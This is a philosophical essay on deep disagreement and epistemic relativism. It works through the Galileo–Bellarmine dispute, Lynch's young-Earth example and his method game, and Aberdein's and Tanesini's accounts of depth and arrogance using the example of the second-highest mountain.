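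Galileo set out his side the same year in his *Letter to the Grand Duchess Christina of Tuscany*. He agreed that the Bible is never false when properly understood, but argued that its authors adapted their words to ordinary people, and so described God as having hands and feet and getting angry. He concluded that discussions of physical questions should begin with "sense-experiences and necessary demonstrations". God had given us senses and reason as well as Scripture, and Galileo did not believe he meant us to leave them unused. He therefore thought it prudent not to commit Scripture to any physical claim that somebody might later disprove.

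Galileo also stated a rule that Bellarmine could have written. If philosophers have soundly demonstrated a physical claim, theologians should show that Scripture does not contradict it. If they have merely asserted it, anything in it contrary to Scripture "must be held undoubtedly false". Galileo added that anyone who wants to condemn a claim must first show that it has not been demonstrated. In support of Copernicus he cited the phases of Venus and the way Mars looks sixty times as large at some times as at others. He wrote in one place that "necessary proofs" now supported the theory, but elsewhere he claimed only that new observations were reinforcing it daily, and mentioned physical effects whose causes could "perhaps" be explained in no other way.

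### From circularity to relativism

In *Philosophy and the Mirror of Nature* (1979), the American philosopher Richard Rorty asked whether we can call Bellarmine unscientific for treating Scripture as evidence about the heavens, and concluded that we can't. Kusch summarises Rorty's reasons in *Epistemic Relativism and Pluralism*. Galileo and Bellarmine had different "grids" for deciding what could be evidence about the planets. We would rule out Scripture by separating science from religion, but this separation emerged only in the later seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, so nobody could have appealed to it in 1615. Rorty thought the dispute was no different in kind from the one between Kerensky and Lenin in 1917 over the future of Russia.

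Rorty argued that no neutral standard of the time showed Bellarmine to be irrational. In *Fear of Knowledge* (2006), Paul Boghossian took Rorty to be defending a stronger claim, epistemic relativism, which he understands as the view that beliefs are justified only relative to some system of epistemic principles, and that no system is more correct than the others. On one version he describes, the sentence "Copernicanism is justified by Galileo's observations" might be true as Galileo assesses it and false as Bellarmine assesses it, with no further fact about which of them is right.

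Boghossian reconstructed an argument for relativism from the circularity of our defences. Using Vanrie and Van Dyck's account of it, we can set it out in six steps:

1. Anyone who tries to justify his epistemic principles has to rely on principles he already accepts.
2. If he meets someone with a fundamentally different system and so needs to justify his own, it is no use showing that his system approves of itself.
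3. Galileo and Bellarmine had fundamentally different systems.
4. So neither could justify his principles against the other's.
5. If nobody can find out which system is correct, there is no point in supposing that one of them is.
6. So neither man's principles were objectively better justified than the other's.

Step 1 extends Alston's view of basic sources, such as the senses, to whole systems. Step 4 is ambiguous. It may mean that neither man could give the other a reason he would recognise, which is plausible if the first three steps are true. Even then, if Alston is right, either man may still have been justified. If step 4 instead means that neither man was justified, it doesn't follow from the first three steps.

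Step 5 is the weakest, because a fact can exist even if we have no way of discovering it. Boghossian accepted that, for this reason, the argument does not strictly prove relativism. But he did not want to rely on this objection, since he thought truths about justification would be of little interest if nobody could ever know them. He attacked steps 2 and 3 instead.

### Boghossian's reply

Boghossian argued, against step 3, that Bellarmine did not have a rival system. To have one, he would need a basic principle that Galileo lacked. The obvious candidate is Revelation, Boghossian's name for the principle that a person has some justification for believing certain claims, including claims about the heavens, if they are the revealed word of God according to the Bible.

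But Bellarmine also relied on his eyes to read the Bible and to tell whether the sun was shining or the moon was half full. In everyday matters he drew inferences as everyone else does. If he let Revelation overrule observation only about the structure of the heavens, he needed a reason for the exception. Boghossian could not find one, since the heavens are only some distance above us, as Bellarmine himself thought.

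So Bellarmine either made an arbitrary exception, which would make his system incoherent and no serious alternative to ours, or did not treat Revelation as a basic principle. Boghossian preferred the second reading, on which Bellarmine thought there was ordinary evidence that the Bible is the word of the Creator, and therefore took its statements about the Creation seriously. He would then have shared Galileo's basic principles and used them to reach a surprising theory about the Bible. Anyone can ask how good the evidence for that theory is.

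Boghossian answered step 2 by saying that we are "blindly entitled" to the system we find ourselves with, so we may use it without first justifying it unless we have legitimate reason to doubt it. To have such a reason, we would have to meet people who really used a coherent and fundamentally different system, not just imagine them, and its track record would have to be impressive enough to make us doubt our own. Until then, we may use our own principles to argue that those principles are correct.

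This resembles Wright's default right to trust our sources and has a similar limitation, since Bellarmine was as entitled to his system as Galileo was to his. Even if entitlement defeats the argument for relativism, it does not show that Bellarmine was less reasonable than Galileo. It is also unclear whose standards decide whether a rival's record is impressive. A record of successful prediction would impress Galileo, but Bellarmine could say that the Copernicans had only saved the appearances again. Vanrie and Van Dyck point out that Boghossian does not explain how anyone could get rid of a legitimate doubt once it had arisen. Boghossian later admitted that such a doubt would probably leave us in "crippling skepticism".

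### Two believers with one Bible

Bellarmine did look through the telescope, although Boghossian repeated a story that he refused. He also asked the Jesuit astronomers at the Collegio Romano for their opinion. Vanrie and Van Dyck add that he disputed neither Galileo's observations nor the conclusion that they ruled out some existing models.

Kinzel and Kusch (2017), in *De-idealizing Disagreement, Rethinking Relativism*, argue that Galileo and Bellarmine both accepted Revelation but disagreed about its scope. Both men divided claims about nature into those that had been demonstrated, those that might yet be, and those that never could be. Both would reinterpret a passage of Scripture if its literal sense conflicted with a demonstrated claim, and both would reject a claim that conflicted with Scripture if it could never be demonstrated. They disagreed about conflicting claims that might yet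 be demonstrated. Bellarmine wanted to treat these as false too, though astronomers could use them as convenient fictions, while Galileo wanted the Church to wait.

On this account, Galileo admitted that nobody had yet demonstrated the Copernican theory, but his letter is less consistent than this suggests. He wrote of "necessary proofs", and his rule about merely asserted claims seems to cover a claim that someone might later demonstrate. Vanrie and Van Dyck reconcile the passages by supposing that he deferred to Scripture only on questions beyond our natural powers, such as whether the stars are alive. This is a charitable reading, and they acknowledge that any interpretation of the letter will be controversial.

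These historical corrections support Boghossian's claim that the two men shared a basic system, since they shared even the principle that was supposed to divide them. But the corrections also undermine his explanation of the dispute, because if Bellarmine's mistake was to accept poor evidence that the Bible is the word of God, Galileo made the same mistake.

Kusch still denies that Galileo and Bellarmine shared a system. He lists ten claims that Bellarmine accepted and Galileo rejected, among them that the case for Aristotelian philosophy is strong and that the Fathers' consensus on literal readings is important. He thinks it is artificial to say that people who disagree this much use the same system. In his view, two systems differ fundamentally when it is hard to imagine a rational supporter of one converting a rational supporter of the other, and switching would feel like a trauma or a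 revolution in thought. But how a change of mind feels is poor evidence about justification. Someone may find it traumatic to accept that his brother is a thief, even when the evidence is overwhelming and he has no new principles to learn.

According to Vanrie and Van Dyck, Galileo and Bellarmine shared two principles but disagreed about which one applied to the motion of the earth. Both accepted that observation and reasoning take precedence on matters that one can demonstrate, and that an inspired reading of the Bible takes precedence on matters of faith. Each could defend his choice of principle only by assuming it was correct. After seeing Bellarmine's letter, Galileo noted that his opponents were begging the question, because they used biblical passages against astronomical arguments that had already put the meaning of those passages in doubt. Bellarmine could have made the same charge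 against Galileo. Vanrie and Van Dyck conclude that both men proceeded rationally, and that there was no fact about which of them did so more rationally.

One could agree that both men were reasonable but conclude, more modestly, that the evidence in 1615 may have been too weak to decide the matter, so both should have suspended judgement. Vanrie and Van Dyck reply that Bellarmine denied that the telescope supplied any grounds for Copernicus, rather than finding those grounds outweighed by the Bible. His letter only partly supports this. He wrote that he had "very great doubts" about a demonstration, and that one should not abandon the Fathers' reading in case of doubt. Here he seems to be discussing how strong a proof would have to be.

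Duncan Pritchard also rejects relativism, for a different reason. According to Kinzel and Kusch, he argues that justification has to aim at truth, and that the relativist cannot respect this if all justification depends on a framework. In later work he claims that people can resolve deep disagreements rationally. Gariazzo (2025), in *Against Pritchard's refutation of epistemic relativism*, objects that Pritchard's examples are unrepresentative, because they have special features that make them resolvable and that not every deep disagreement shares. With any general answer of this kind, we still have to find out which features the dispute of 1615 had.

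### What a demonstration could have settled

Bellarmine told Foscarini that he would accept a demonstration that the earth moves. He and Galileo agreed that a demonstrated truth about nature overrides the literal sense of Scripture, so if Galileo had produced such a demonstration, both would have had to accept its conclusion. Their agreement seems to violate non-arbitration, Lynch's condition that the parties share no further principle that could settle their dispute.

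But the concession may have meant less than it seems to. Bellarmine did not say what a demonstration would be like, and he could have dismissed any astronomical success as another case of saving the appearances. He also used Scripture to judge whether a demonstration was likely. He wrote that Solomon, who described the sun as rising and returning to its place, had wisdom from God and was unlikely to affirm something contrary to what people could demonstrate. This argument assumes the literal reading when estimating how likely Bellarmine was to have to give it up. Kinzel and Kusch think he probably believed the question could not be settled by demonstration, in which case he risked nothing by promising to accept one.

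But he wrote only that this was "not likely", and his letter left Galileo several ways to reply. Bellarmine's remark about the ship was an appeal to the senses, which an astronomer could answer by explaining why we would not feel the earth move. According to Vanrie and Van Dyck, Galileo worked on this problem in his *Dialogue* of 1632. Galileo also had some evidence that people can go wrong when they take their physics from Scripture. In his letter to Christina he recalled that several authors had quoted the Bible to prove that Jupiter has no moons, and that everyone had since seen the moons. Bellarmine could reply that those authors lacked the Fathers' consensus. But he accepted what the telescope showed, so he could recognise their failure as a reason for caution.

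According to Kusch, Galileo and Bellarmine agreed, among other things, that the Church should not commit itself too early to readings of difficult passages, in case a demonstration later contradicts them. Galileo built much of his letter on this idea and supported it with quotations from Augustine, whose authority Bellarmine could not dismiss. He was giving Bellarmine reasons, in Lynch and Silva's sense. Bellarmine could answer, from principles Galileo shared, that the passages in dispute were not difficult, because the Church Fathers agreed about them.

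Non-arbitration probably did not hold for the question of whether the earth moves. Both men accepted demonstration as the standard, but in 1615 nobody could meet it. Galileo could rule out Ptolemy's system but not Tycho's. In *Galileo's Considerations on the Copernican Opinion*, he complained that some opponents were telling the judges that philosophy had already demonstrated the earth's stability. There would have been little point in making or contesting this claim if demonstration had not mattered to both sides.

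The harder question was what to believe, and what to let others teach, until somebody had a demonstration. Galileo and Bellarmine shared two rules that applied here but had no agreed way of choosing between them. This is close to what Smith and Lynch call a sub-principle disagreement. It is the best candidate for a deep disagreement in the case, though much narrower than a clash between science and religion.

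Galileo accused some theologians of arrogance. He wrote that they claimed authority over subjects they had never studied, and thought themselves "not bound to answer the opposing reasons". He compared them to a despot who, though neither a doctor nor an architect, prescribes medicines and puts up buildings as he pleases. The accusation does not fit Bellarmine, whose letter was courteous and who gave his reasons and named something that would change his mind. It fits what the Church did next better. In February 1616 the Inquisition called the doctrine of a motionless sun "foolish and absurd in philosophy, and formally heretical", and a week later the Congregation of the Index suspended Copernicus's book pending correction. Galileo had warned Christina that if the Church condemned the theory, people might one day see a proof of something it was heresy to believe. The decision also made the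 proof Bellarmine had asked for harder to find, because Catholic astronomers could no longer openly defend the theory as true.

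## A creationist and a geologist on the age of the Earth

Bellarmine promised to reinterpret Scripture if anyone demonstrated that the earth moves. In 2010, Lynch invented a believer who makes no such promise to illustrate his account of deep disagreement. Crampton (2024) retells the story in *Desacuerdos profundos basados en principios fundamentales y la posibilidad de resolución racional*. Abel tells Cain that the Earth is only 7,000 years old. Cain, arguing as a geologist would, answers that a much older Earth best explains the fossil record. Abel allows that this kind of inference from fossils and historical records sometimes works, but he thinks the best way to learn about the distant past is to consult the Holy Book, which overrides any evidence against it. Cain scoffs at this and holds that the book is no guide to the distant past and that inference from the fossil and historical record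 is the only reliable method.

### How deep the dispute goes

Cain and Abel meet Lynch's first two conditions because they both want to know how old the Earth is and their methods give incompatible answers. Lynch thought they also meet the other two, since they share no further principle that would settle the matter and each can defend his method only by relying on it.

Crampton thinks these last two conditions add nothing to Lynch's definition, which already limits deep disagreements to fundamental principles. But Cain's principle does not look fundamental, because he can support his trust in the fossil record by observation, memory and induction. Abel rejects none of these, and he needs observation himself to read the book.

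Abel rejects Cain's ranking of the two methods. In *After the Spade Turns* (2016), Lynch separated principles about whether a source is reliable from comparative principles, which rank one source above another on some range of questions. He reserved the term "deep disagreement" for disputes about reliability, but held that we can translate disputes about ranking into disputes about reliability. The translation is lopsided here, because Cain denies that the book is reliable about the distant past, whereas Abel denies only that the fossil record is reliable when it contradicts the book.

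Cain can use this. Nichols and Penner (2019), in *Nuclear Chemistry and Medicine*, address real believers in a young Earth. Doctors successfully use radioactive isotopes to image the body and radioiodine to treat patients. They argue that the best explanation of this success is that nuclear chemistry is mostly correct. But the same chemistry entails the standard models of radiometric dating, which make the Earth about 4.6 billion years old. Nichols and Penner conclude that young-Earth believers cannot accept the medicine while rejecting the date.

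Abel could recognise this as a reason, since he sometimes accepts inference to the best explanation. He might reply that the treatments test how atoms decay now, not how they decayed before anyone observed them. That is a claim about physics, and Cain could answer it with more physics. Or Abel might say that no medical success could count against the book. Only this second reply would leave them unable to argue further, so if the dispute is deep, the reason is Abel's rule that the book overrides any conflicting evidence.

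### Two methods that grade each other

An invented example shows what happens when each man defends his method by its track record. Cain and Abel choose ten events and date each one by both methods, counting two dates as matching if they are within fifty years of each other. The dates match for two fairly recent events, the burning of a city and the death of a king. For the other eight, which include the first fish and the carving of a canyon, the fossil and historical record gives much earlier dates than the book. Abel then scores both lists against the book, and Cain scores them against the fossil and historical record.

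| | Dates from the book | Dates from the record |
|---|---|---|
| Abel's marks, with the book as key | 10 out of 10 | 2 out of 10 |
| Cain's marks, with the record as key | 2 out of 10 | 10 out of 10 |

Each man can now give a track-record argument that his own method is reliable, because it was right ten times out of ten, and that the other man's is not, because it was right only twice. By his own key, his premises are true, and his induction is as good as the other man's. But he cannot persuade the other man, who thinks the key is wrong.

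The symmetry does not depend on these particular numbers. If two methods agree on *k* questions out of *n*, each scores *n* by its own key and *k* by the other's, whatever the truth is. The table would look the same if the record were right about all ten events, if the book were, or if both were wrong about the eight they disagree on. Still, an onlooker can tell from it that the methods cannot both be reliable. Both may be right about the two matching dates, but at most one is right about each of the others, so the two lists together contain at most twelve right answers. If one method got nine right, the other got no more than three. On Alston's view, therefore, at most one of the men has justified his conclusion.

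A third method for checking the other two could break the tie. Suppose that both men trust counts of the yearly layers of mud in a lake, and that these counts date four of the ten events, including the two on which the record and the book agree. If the counts match the record on all four, the record scores four out of four and the book two out of four. Under Lynch's non-arbitration condition, Cain and Abel have no such method. Yet Abel might accept the lake as a fair test beforehand and reject it once it contradicted the book. His ranking rule permits this, so under that rule no count could ever be evidence against the book.

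The full marks are no better evidence than Roxanne's checks on her fuel gauge. In a stricter test, each man would date every event twice, Cain using two different isotopes and Abel using two different passages. If the passages gave different dates, Abel's own principles would give him a reason for doubt, and Cain could point this out without asking him to trust fossils.

Whether Cain is arrogant to scoff depends on his reason. If he rejects the book because only the book supports it, but uses the record to justify trusting the record, he exempts his own method from a demand he makes of Abel's. A better complaint is that Cain can say which results would make him give up a date, such as two isotopes giving different ages, whereas Abel lets nothing outside the book count against it. Abel might answer that he granted Cain's method some authority and Cain granted his none. That is a fair criticism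 of Cain's manners, but Abel concedes little if he sides with the book in every conflict.

### Lynch's method game

Lynch accepted that Cain and Abel cannot persuade each other with epistemic reasons, but he thought they might still have practical ones. A practical reason to use a method does not depend on the method being reliable. They also face a practical question, because their society has to decide which methods to *privilege*, that is, which to teach in schools, use in evaluating research, and prefer when methods conflict.

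Lynch's model was John Rawls, the American political philosopher, who asked what principles of justice people would choose for their society without knowing their place in it. Lynch's players instead choose methods for an imaginary world, W. They may not assume that any method is more reliable in W than another, or that any picture of the ultimate nature of reality is more accurate. They know that they will have to live in W, but they do not know all the methods that their upbringing, education or religion will make them want to use there.

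A player in this position cannot choose the Holy Book because it is true, or because she expects to be a priest. Lynch thought self-interest would lead her to prefer methods with four features:

- *Repeatable* methods give similar results in similar cases, so people of any social position can use them again and again.
- *Adaptable* methods work on many kinds of problem and data, which is useful to someone who doesn't know what problems she will face.
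- *Public* methods are ones whose success more than one person can judge. A player would not want to depend on a method that only one person could assess, since she is unlikely to be that person.
- *Widespread* methods are ones that many people can actually use.

Lynch called such methods democratic because choosing them gives each player the best chance of being able to use them and to check how others use them. He accepted that players already rely on some methods when they reason about which to choose, but the rules allow them to use whatever methods they have, as long as they do not assume that these will be reliable in W.

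Lynch developed the game in his book *In Praise of Reason* (2012). As Whitcomb explains in his review of the book, the players now know that the imaginary world looks like ours and that its people think much as we do, and they keep their own values. Lynch expected them to choose methods that are natural (people use them automatically or easily) and transparent (others can easily double-check the results), and whose results whole groups tend to judge over time. He argued that observation, deduction and induction have all these features and that consulting the Bible does not. Powerful people might use an interpretation of the Bible to impose their will, because ordinary people cannot easily check it, and someone who may turn out to be powerless has a reason to avoid that.

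In *After the Spade Turns*, Lynch called his approach epistemic contractarianism. Crampton finds little difference between the 2010 and 2016 procedures, but Lynch was now more explicit that the procedure is meant to give reasons that do not depend on whether a principle is true or on what the players currently prefer. He was also more cautious about the result. He wrote that someone would still have to show which methods have the democratic virtues, so the approach does not itself give a direct reason to favour any particular principle. He claimed only that its reasons would persuade anyone who would reach the same conclusion in an ideal state of epistemic and social equality, which may not include Abel as he is now.

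### Whether a believer would play

Whitcomb doubts that religious players would choose as Lynch predicts. They do not know which methods are reliable in the imaginary world, but they still have their values, which may include the belief that people ought to respect God. They might therefore want the society to privilege Bible interpretation regardless of how reliable it is. Crampton asks more generally why anyone must accept the democratic virtues. A player might prefer to gamble on methods that bring social advantages. If two people disagree about which virtues matter, and each can defend his choice only with a circular argument, they have replaced a deep disagreement about methods with one about virtues.

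Some believers may be unable to play the game. Crampton imagines María, who believes in God because of what she experiences when she prays, reads the Bible or goes to church, and Juan, who is sceptical. Before they can choose methods for W, they have to assume that W has some regularity, because no method would work in a chaotic world. María says that God is the source of all regularity, so she cannot imagine an orderly world without him. Juan replies that including God would break Lynch's rule against favouring one picture of reality. Crampton concludes that nobody can play the game, because someone will object to any picture we start from.

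This claim is too strong. In the 2012 version, the players know how the imaginary world appears but need not agree about why. Many religious people could choose methods on this basis while privately believing that God keeps the world in order. But playing the game does require María to set aside a belief that she thinks bears on every question about what to trust. She can refuse without being inconsistent, and Lynch has not given her a reason she must recognise.

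Even if everyone agrees to play and accepts the democratic virtues, it is unclear which methods would win. Crampton argues that María's way of perceiving the sacred has all four virtues on the 2010 list. She can repeat it at every service, apply it to many questions about what is holy, and compare her experiences with those of many other people. If Juan objects that he has no such experiences, she can point out that people born blind have no experience of colour. The Danish philosopher Klemens Kappel had already objected in 2012 that it is hard to see how Lynch's constraints identify any epistemic principles. The Holy Book itself meets those constraints fairly well, since any literate person can open it at the right page, whereas few people can date a rock and most of us take the geologists' word for it. Lynch can reply that other laboratories can check a geologist's result, and that readers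 of the same page often disagree about what it means.

Whitcomb shows that the virtues on the 2012 list, apart from naturalness, also belong to some very bad methods, such as suspending judgement about everything, believing everything, or always treating the evidence as if it were the opposite of what it is. Other people could easily check that someone was following any of these methods, and she could apply it to any problem and get the same result each time. We reject these methods because they do not lead us to the truth, but the players are not allowed to assume anything about which methods do.

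### From practical reasons to belief

Even if the game led people to choose the methods of science, their reasons would be the wrong kind for a sceptic. Machuca, in a 2013 review of *In Praise of Reason*, points out that the sceptic asked for non-circular evidence that our basic methods are reliable. Lynch instead gives a reason why adopting them is in our interest. An ancient sceptic such as Sextus Empiricus could accept that some rules are useful and still suspend judgement about whether they lead to the truth.

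Lynch anticipated this objection. He answered that practical reasons have epistemic consequences, because someone who commits to a principle stops inquiring into its truth for the time being and treats the method it endorses as reliable when she forms beliefs. If it is rational to make this commitment, he thought, it is also rational to use the method and hold the beliefs it produces. Machuca asks why the commitment has to involve belief, since one can accept a principle for some purpose without believing it.

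Machuca seems right about this. Abel could still believe that the Earth is 7,000 years old while agreeing that public schools should teach what geologists find, because he would not want another sect's book in the classroom. He and Cain would then have settled an important practical question, but not the one they began with. Lynch might reasonably be content with that, given his concern with civility.

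Lynch appeals to respect to get from what people would choose in a game to what a real society should do. He holds that citizens are free and equal, and owe each other reasons for their policies that everyone can appreciate from a common point of view. Whitcomb objects that we do not always wrong people by relying on reasons they don't recognise. If someone refuses to believe that anything is a reason for anything, we may have to disregard her when we make policy, and this is hardly objectionable. Lagewaard (2021), in *An agonistic response to deep disagreement*, has the opposite worry, that restricting which reasons count in public may exclude the reasons of marginalised people. The two objections are compatible, since it may be harmless to disregard a sceptic about all reasons but unjust to disregard a minority whose reasons merely look strange to the majority.

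### Whether Abel may keep his belief

If neither man can persuade the other, each has to decide whether to keep his belief. Ranalli discusses a similar disagreement between Mia, a Christian creationist, and Pia, an atheist who accepts only scientific explanations. On the conciliatory view, each woman should give some weight to the other's fundamental principles and become less confident of her own. On the steadfast view, each may sometimes be right to remain as confident as she was.

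Kirk Lougheed defends another answer in his 2019 thesis, *Disagreement and Change of View*. He argues that a researcher may be justified in keeping a disputed belief because of what she and others stand to learn if she does. He also applies this idea to whole worldviews there, and took it up again in a 2020 paper. According to Ranalli, Lougheed requires someone who meets a peer with a rival worldview to examine whether her own is the better theory, by asking whether it is consistent, fits the scientific data, explains everything it ought to explain, makes good predictions, and does all this simply. In doing so, she will also come to understand it better.

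Ranalli objects first that people can examine a rival view unfairly. Mia might search Pia's worldview for faults and her own only for merits, without noticing. He therefore adds that the examination should be open-minded. But he does not think we have to take every alternative seriously, and says it is not irrational to decline to examine a colleague's Holocaust denial. Whether an alternative deserves attention depends partly on whether we already have good reason to think it false. This seems right about Holocaust denial, but it gives Mia and Pia little guidance, since each thinks she has good reason to believe the other's worldview is false.

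Ranalli's main objection is that Lougheed asks too much. Few people could compare two worldviews in this way, and a grocery clerk who has never tried is not irrational for having a worldview. Ranalli would praise somebody for making the comparison, but would not blame them for failing to make it. He points out that ordinary people may rationally believe in evolution because they learned about it at school, without comparing it with its rivals. The comparison is also not enough to justify belief. An anthropologist who studied two new religious movements might find that one had the better theory and still have no reason to think its doctrines true.

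Ranalli also doubts that future benefits can justify a belief now. Suppose he falsely believes that there is gold under his apartment, and will discover the truth only if he keeps believing it. The later discovery seems irrelevant to whether his belief is rational today.

If Ranalli is right, Abel is not irrational merely because he has never compared his worldview with Cain's, but it does not follow that his belief is rational. The comparison with school science would help him only if the people who taught him about the Holy Book were as trustworthy about the age of the Earth as a science teacher, and Cain denies that they were. Ranalli himself cites psychological evidence that people hold on to worldviews mainly to protect their identity and manage their emotions. Someone impressed by this evidence might accept Lougheed's demanding standard and conclude that most of us do not hold our worldviews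 rationally.

### Pessimists and optimists

Philosophers have proposed many other responses to deep disagreement. Scott Aikin sorted them in a 2019 survey, which Aberdein reproduces in *Arrogance and Deep Disagreement*. Pessimists hold that argument is impossible in a deep disagreement, while optimists hold that it is possible and can be effective.

Some pessimists, such as Chris Campolo, advise people not to engage, and would tell Cain to change the subject. Others, whom Aikin calls polemical, recommend techniques other than ordinary argument. For example, Cain might take Abel to a canyon and hope that Abel comes to see the rocks differently. Wittgenstein wrote that "at the end of reasons comes persuasion", and gave the example of missionaries converting natives. Aberdein finds this somewhat sinister, and warns that such persuasion may have worse consequences than we are willing to accept.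 He also notes that Aikin's polemical category is ambiguous, because it includes both giving up argument and arguing in an unusual form.

Aikin classes Lynch among the practical optimists, who hold that people in deep disagreements should argue because the alternatives are worse. Prudential optimists say we can only find out whether a disagreement is deep by continuing to argue. If Cain had walked away after Abel's first remark, he would never have learned that Abel sometimes accepts inference from fossils. Arbitrational optimists think an impartial third party can resolve some cases, as when a court decides what a school may teach. The court's ruling would settle what happens in the classroom, but Abel would have no reason to change his mind unless he trusted the court about the age of the Earth.

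Supplemental optimists expect argument to uncover or create shared reasons, and the argument from nuclear medicine is an attempt to do this. Theoretical optimists, among them Richard Feldman, deny that people who disagree can lack all common ground. They argue that Cain can recognise that Abel disagrees with him only if he sees Abel as someone he could argue with. That may be true, but the two men could share enough to understand each other and still too little to settle how old the Earth is.

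On the internal approach, a person argues from claims that his opponent accepts, whether or not he accepts them himself. Crampton calls his detailed example a bridge reason because it connects principles of different kinds. Suppose María is a vegan who believes that eating meat is wrong. Her sacred experiences tell her that the Bible is a reliable guide to morality, but the Bible treats eating meat as normal. Juan can point out this conflict even if he enjoys steak himself. María could then give up her veganism, decide that the Bible is not reliable about morals, or stop trusting her sacred experiences. Crampton admits that the second option would disturb her beliefs least and leave the original dispute unresolved. But if Juan found many such conflicts, she might eventually find it easier to stop trusting her sacred experiences. Cain could use the same approach if he found two passages in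 the Holy Book that gave different ages for the Earth.

Lagewaard's own proposal does not fit neatly on either side of Aikin's division. It is *agonistic*, meaning that it treats conflict as a valuable part of democracy and does not aim at consensus. Like the pessimists, Lagewaard doubts that Lynch's game would bring people to agree. But on the agonistic view, everyone, including people whose reasons the game would rule out, should keep contesting each other's views in public rather than fall silent. Cain and Abel could do this for the rest of their lives, but some practical decisions would still have to be made, such as which geology textbook their children's school should use.

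## The second-highest mountain and the nature of arrogance

However long Cain argues, Abel does not change his mind. Perhaps their principles really clash, as Lynch intended, or perhaps Abel is too arrogant to listen. Cain may find it hard to tell which, and Aberdein argues that people often confuse the two. He introduces the problem with a disagreement about mountains, a subject few readers feel strongly about.

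### Alice, Bob and the South Summit

Alice asks Bob which mountain is the second highest in the world. Bob thinks it is Kanchenjunga and Alice isn't sure, so they look it up on Wikipedia. Everest is 8,848 metres high, K2 is 8,611 and Kanchenjunga is 8,586, so Bob was wrong. So far they are like Fogelin's baseball fans with their record book.

Then Alice remembers that Everest has two peaks. They find that its South Summit, at 8,749 metres, is 138 metres higher than K2 but isn't on the list. Bob suggests that the list allows only one peak per mountain. Alice points out that Gasherbrum has four summits in the top twenty and decides that Wikipedia has made a mistake. Bob thinks they must be overlooking something.

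They ask Charley, a mountaineer, who explains topographic prominence, a measure of how much a peak sticks up. A climber on K2 would have to descend thousands of feet before climbing anything higher. From the South Summit she would descend only about thirty feet before starting up to the main summit. Lists of the highest peaks set a minimum prominence, and even the most inclusive ones require about a hundred feet. This satisfies Bob. Alice replies that the South Summit is still a peak, however small, and belongs in second place whatever the geographers say.

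Aberdein thinks this could be a deep disagreement. Alice and Bob both want to identify the second-highest mountain, but Alice goes by height alone, while Bob accepts the geographers' threshold. If Alice won't accept any expert's account, they may have no further principle to settle the matter. Aberdein admits that we haven't heard enough to know whether each could defend their principle only with a circular argument.

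A simpler diagnosis is that they disagree only about what the word "mountain" means, since they agree about every height and about the thirty-foot drop. If they agreed to call the South Summit the second-highest summit and K2 the second-highest mountain, they might have nothing left to argue about. Bob could also apply Alice's own rule against her. If every peak counts, however small, then the second-highest mountain is probably some hump of snow a few steps from the top of Everest. Alice presumably doesn't want to say that, so she needs a minimum size too, and she disagrees with the geographers only about what it should be.

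### How far each side must climb down

Aberdein also uses prominence to measure how deep a disagreement is. The prominence of a peak is the smallest vertical distance one must descend from it to reach a higher point. Suppose an island has three peaks in a row, 900, 700 and 500 metres high, with a pass at 300 metres between the first two and another at 400 metres between the second and third. The highest peak has a prominence of 900 metres, because one would have to leave the island to find anything higher. The middle peak has a prominence of 400 metres, and the lowest 100 metres.

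To meet at the pass between their peaks, a woman on the 700-metre peak has to climb down 300 metres and a man on the 500-metre peak has to climb down 100. The smaller descent, his 100 metres, is the prominence of the lower peak. If she were on the highest peak, they would have to meet at the lower pass, and he would climb down 200 metres and she 600. Aberdein calls his 200 metres the relative prominence of his peak with respect to hers.

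In the analogy, two people reach level ground when they suspend judgement about the matter at issue for as long as they argue. Aberdein suggests that height corresponds to entrenchment, meaning how firmly the disputed points, or the principles behind them, are fixed in each person's beliefs. He rules out strength of feeling because, as Fogelin said, a deep disagreement need not be heated. He also rules out the proportion of their beliefs that people would have to revise, because a deep disagreement may concern very little. Lists of mountains have a threshold, and he similarly reserves "deep" for disagreements that reach the worldview of at least one party.

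On this analogy, depth is a matter of degree, and people can be wrong about how deep their own disagreement is. The analogy also suggests that the threshold is partly up to us. Geographers have traditionally used thresholds of 100, 300 or 2,000 feet, and over 250 times as many peaks meet the lowest as meet the highest.

But the analogy does not quite match Aberdein's definition. Suppose an astrologer argues with a neighbour who has never thought much about astrology. To reach common ground, the astrologer would have to give up her life's work, while the neighbour would have to give up hardly anything. Prominence measures the shorter descent, which makes this disagreement shallow, but Aberdein's threshold depends on the longer one, which makes it deep. There is also no unit for entrenchment. The closest we can get is to ask what else a person would have to give up along with the disputed belief.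 By that test the argument about K2 is shallow, because Alice could drop her claim about the South Summit without changing her mind about anything else she cares about.

If she still refuses, her character may explain why. Aberdein quotes John Stuart Mill's remark that when an opinion rests only on feeling, people become more convinced of it the worse it does in argument. Aberdein pictures such people racing up the highest peak they can find and refusing to come down.

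### Rival accounts of arrogance

In 2011 David Cameron, then the British prime minister, told the opposition politician Angela Eagle to "calm down, dear" when she challenged his policies in Parliament. In *Calm Down Dear*, Alessandra Tanesini interprets this as an attempt to stop Eagle's words from counting as a contribution to the debate. She uses the case to introduce an account of arrogance based on what people owe each other when they assert something.

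According to Tanesini, a speaker who makes an assertion becomes both *accountable* and *answerable* for it. She is accountable because others may blame her if they rely on her word and she wasn't entitled to give it. She is answerable because she must be ready to give reasons if someone properly challenges her. A haughty person accepts accountability but thinks he is exempt from answerability. He expects others to take his word, as Catholics take the pope's when he speaks *ex cathedra*, and treats their questions as insults. An arrogant person, in Tanesini's strict sense, rejects accountability too. He is convinced that a claim must be correct because it is his, like an umpire who insists that a player is out because he said so.

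Tanesini also states the contrast more loosely, describing haughtiness as disrespect for other speakers and arrogance as unwillingness to submit to the norms of conversation and debate. Aberdein adopts this version, which makes a refusal to give reasons sound like arrogance, although Tanesini's detailed account treats it as haughtiness. Cardiff University's *Arrogant Pride and Alternative Facts* (2017), a short statement of the same view, calls both attitudes arrogant. The label matters less than the fact that, in both, the speaker claims an exemption he would not grant to others.

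On this account, thinking oneself superior is not enough for arrogance. A researcher who overrates her abilities may be honestly mistaken, while one who does know more than his teammates may still be arrogant if he rudely dismisses their suggestions. A speaker may also ignore a malicious question without being haughty. Listeners have duties too, though they need not believe what they hear or even ask about it. If Bob doubts Alice's claim and asks Charley in front of her whether it is true, without first asking her why she believes it, he ignores her offer to defend it.

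In *Arrogance, Anger and Debate*, Tanesini (2018) explains why haughty people often get angry when someone questions them. Their self-esteem depends on feeling better than others, so they are insecure and see threats everywhere. They also believe they have a right not to be challenged, so they take an ordinary question as a wrong against them. She cites psychological studies of people who rate themselves highly on questionnaires but show low self-esteem on indirect tests. These people are more prone to boasting and anger.

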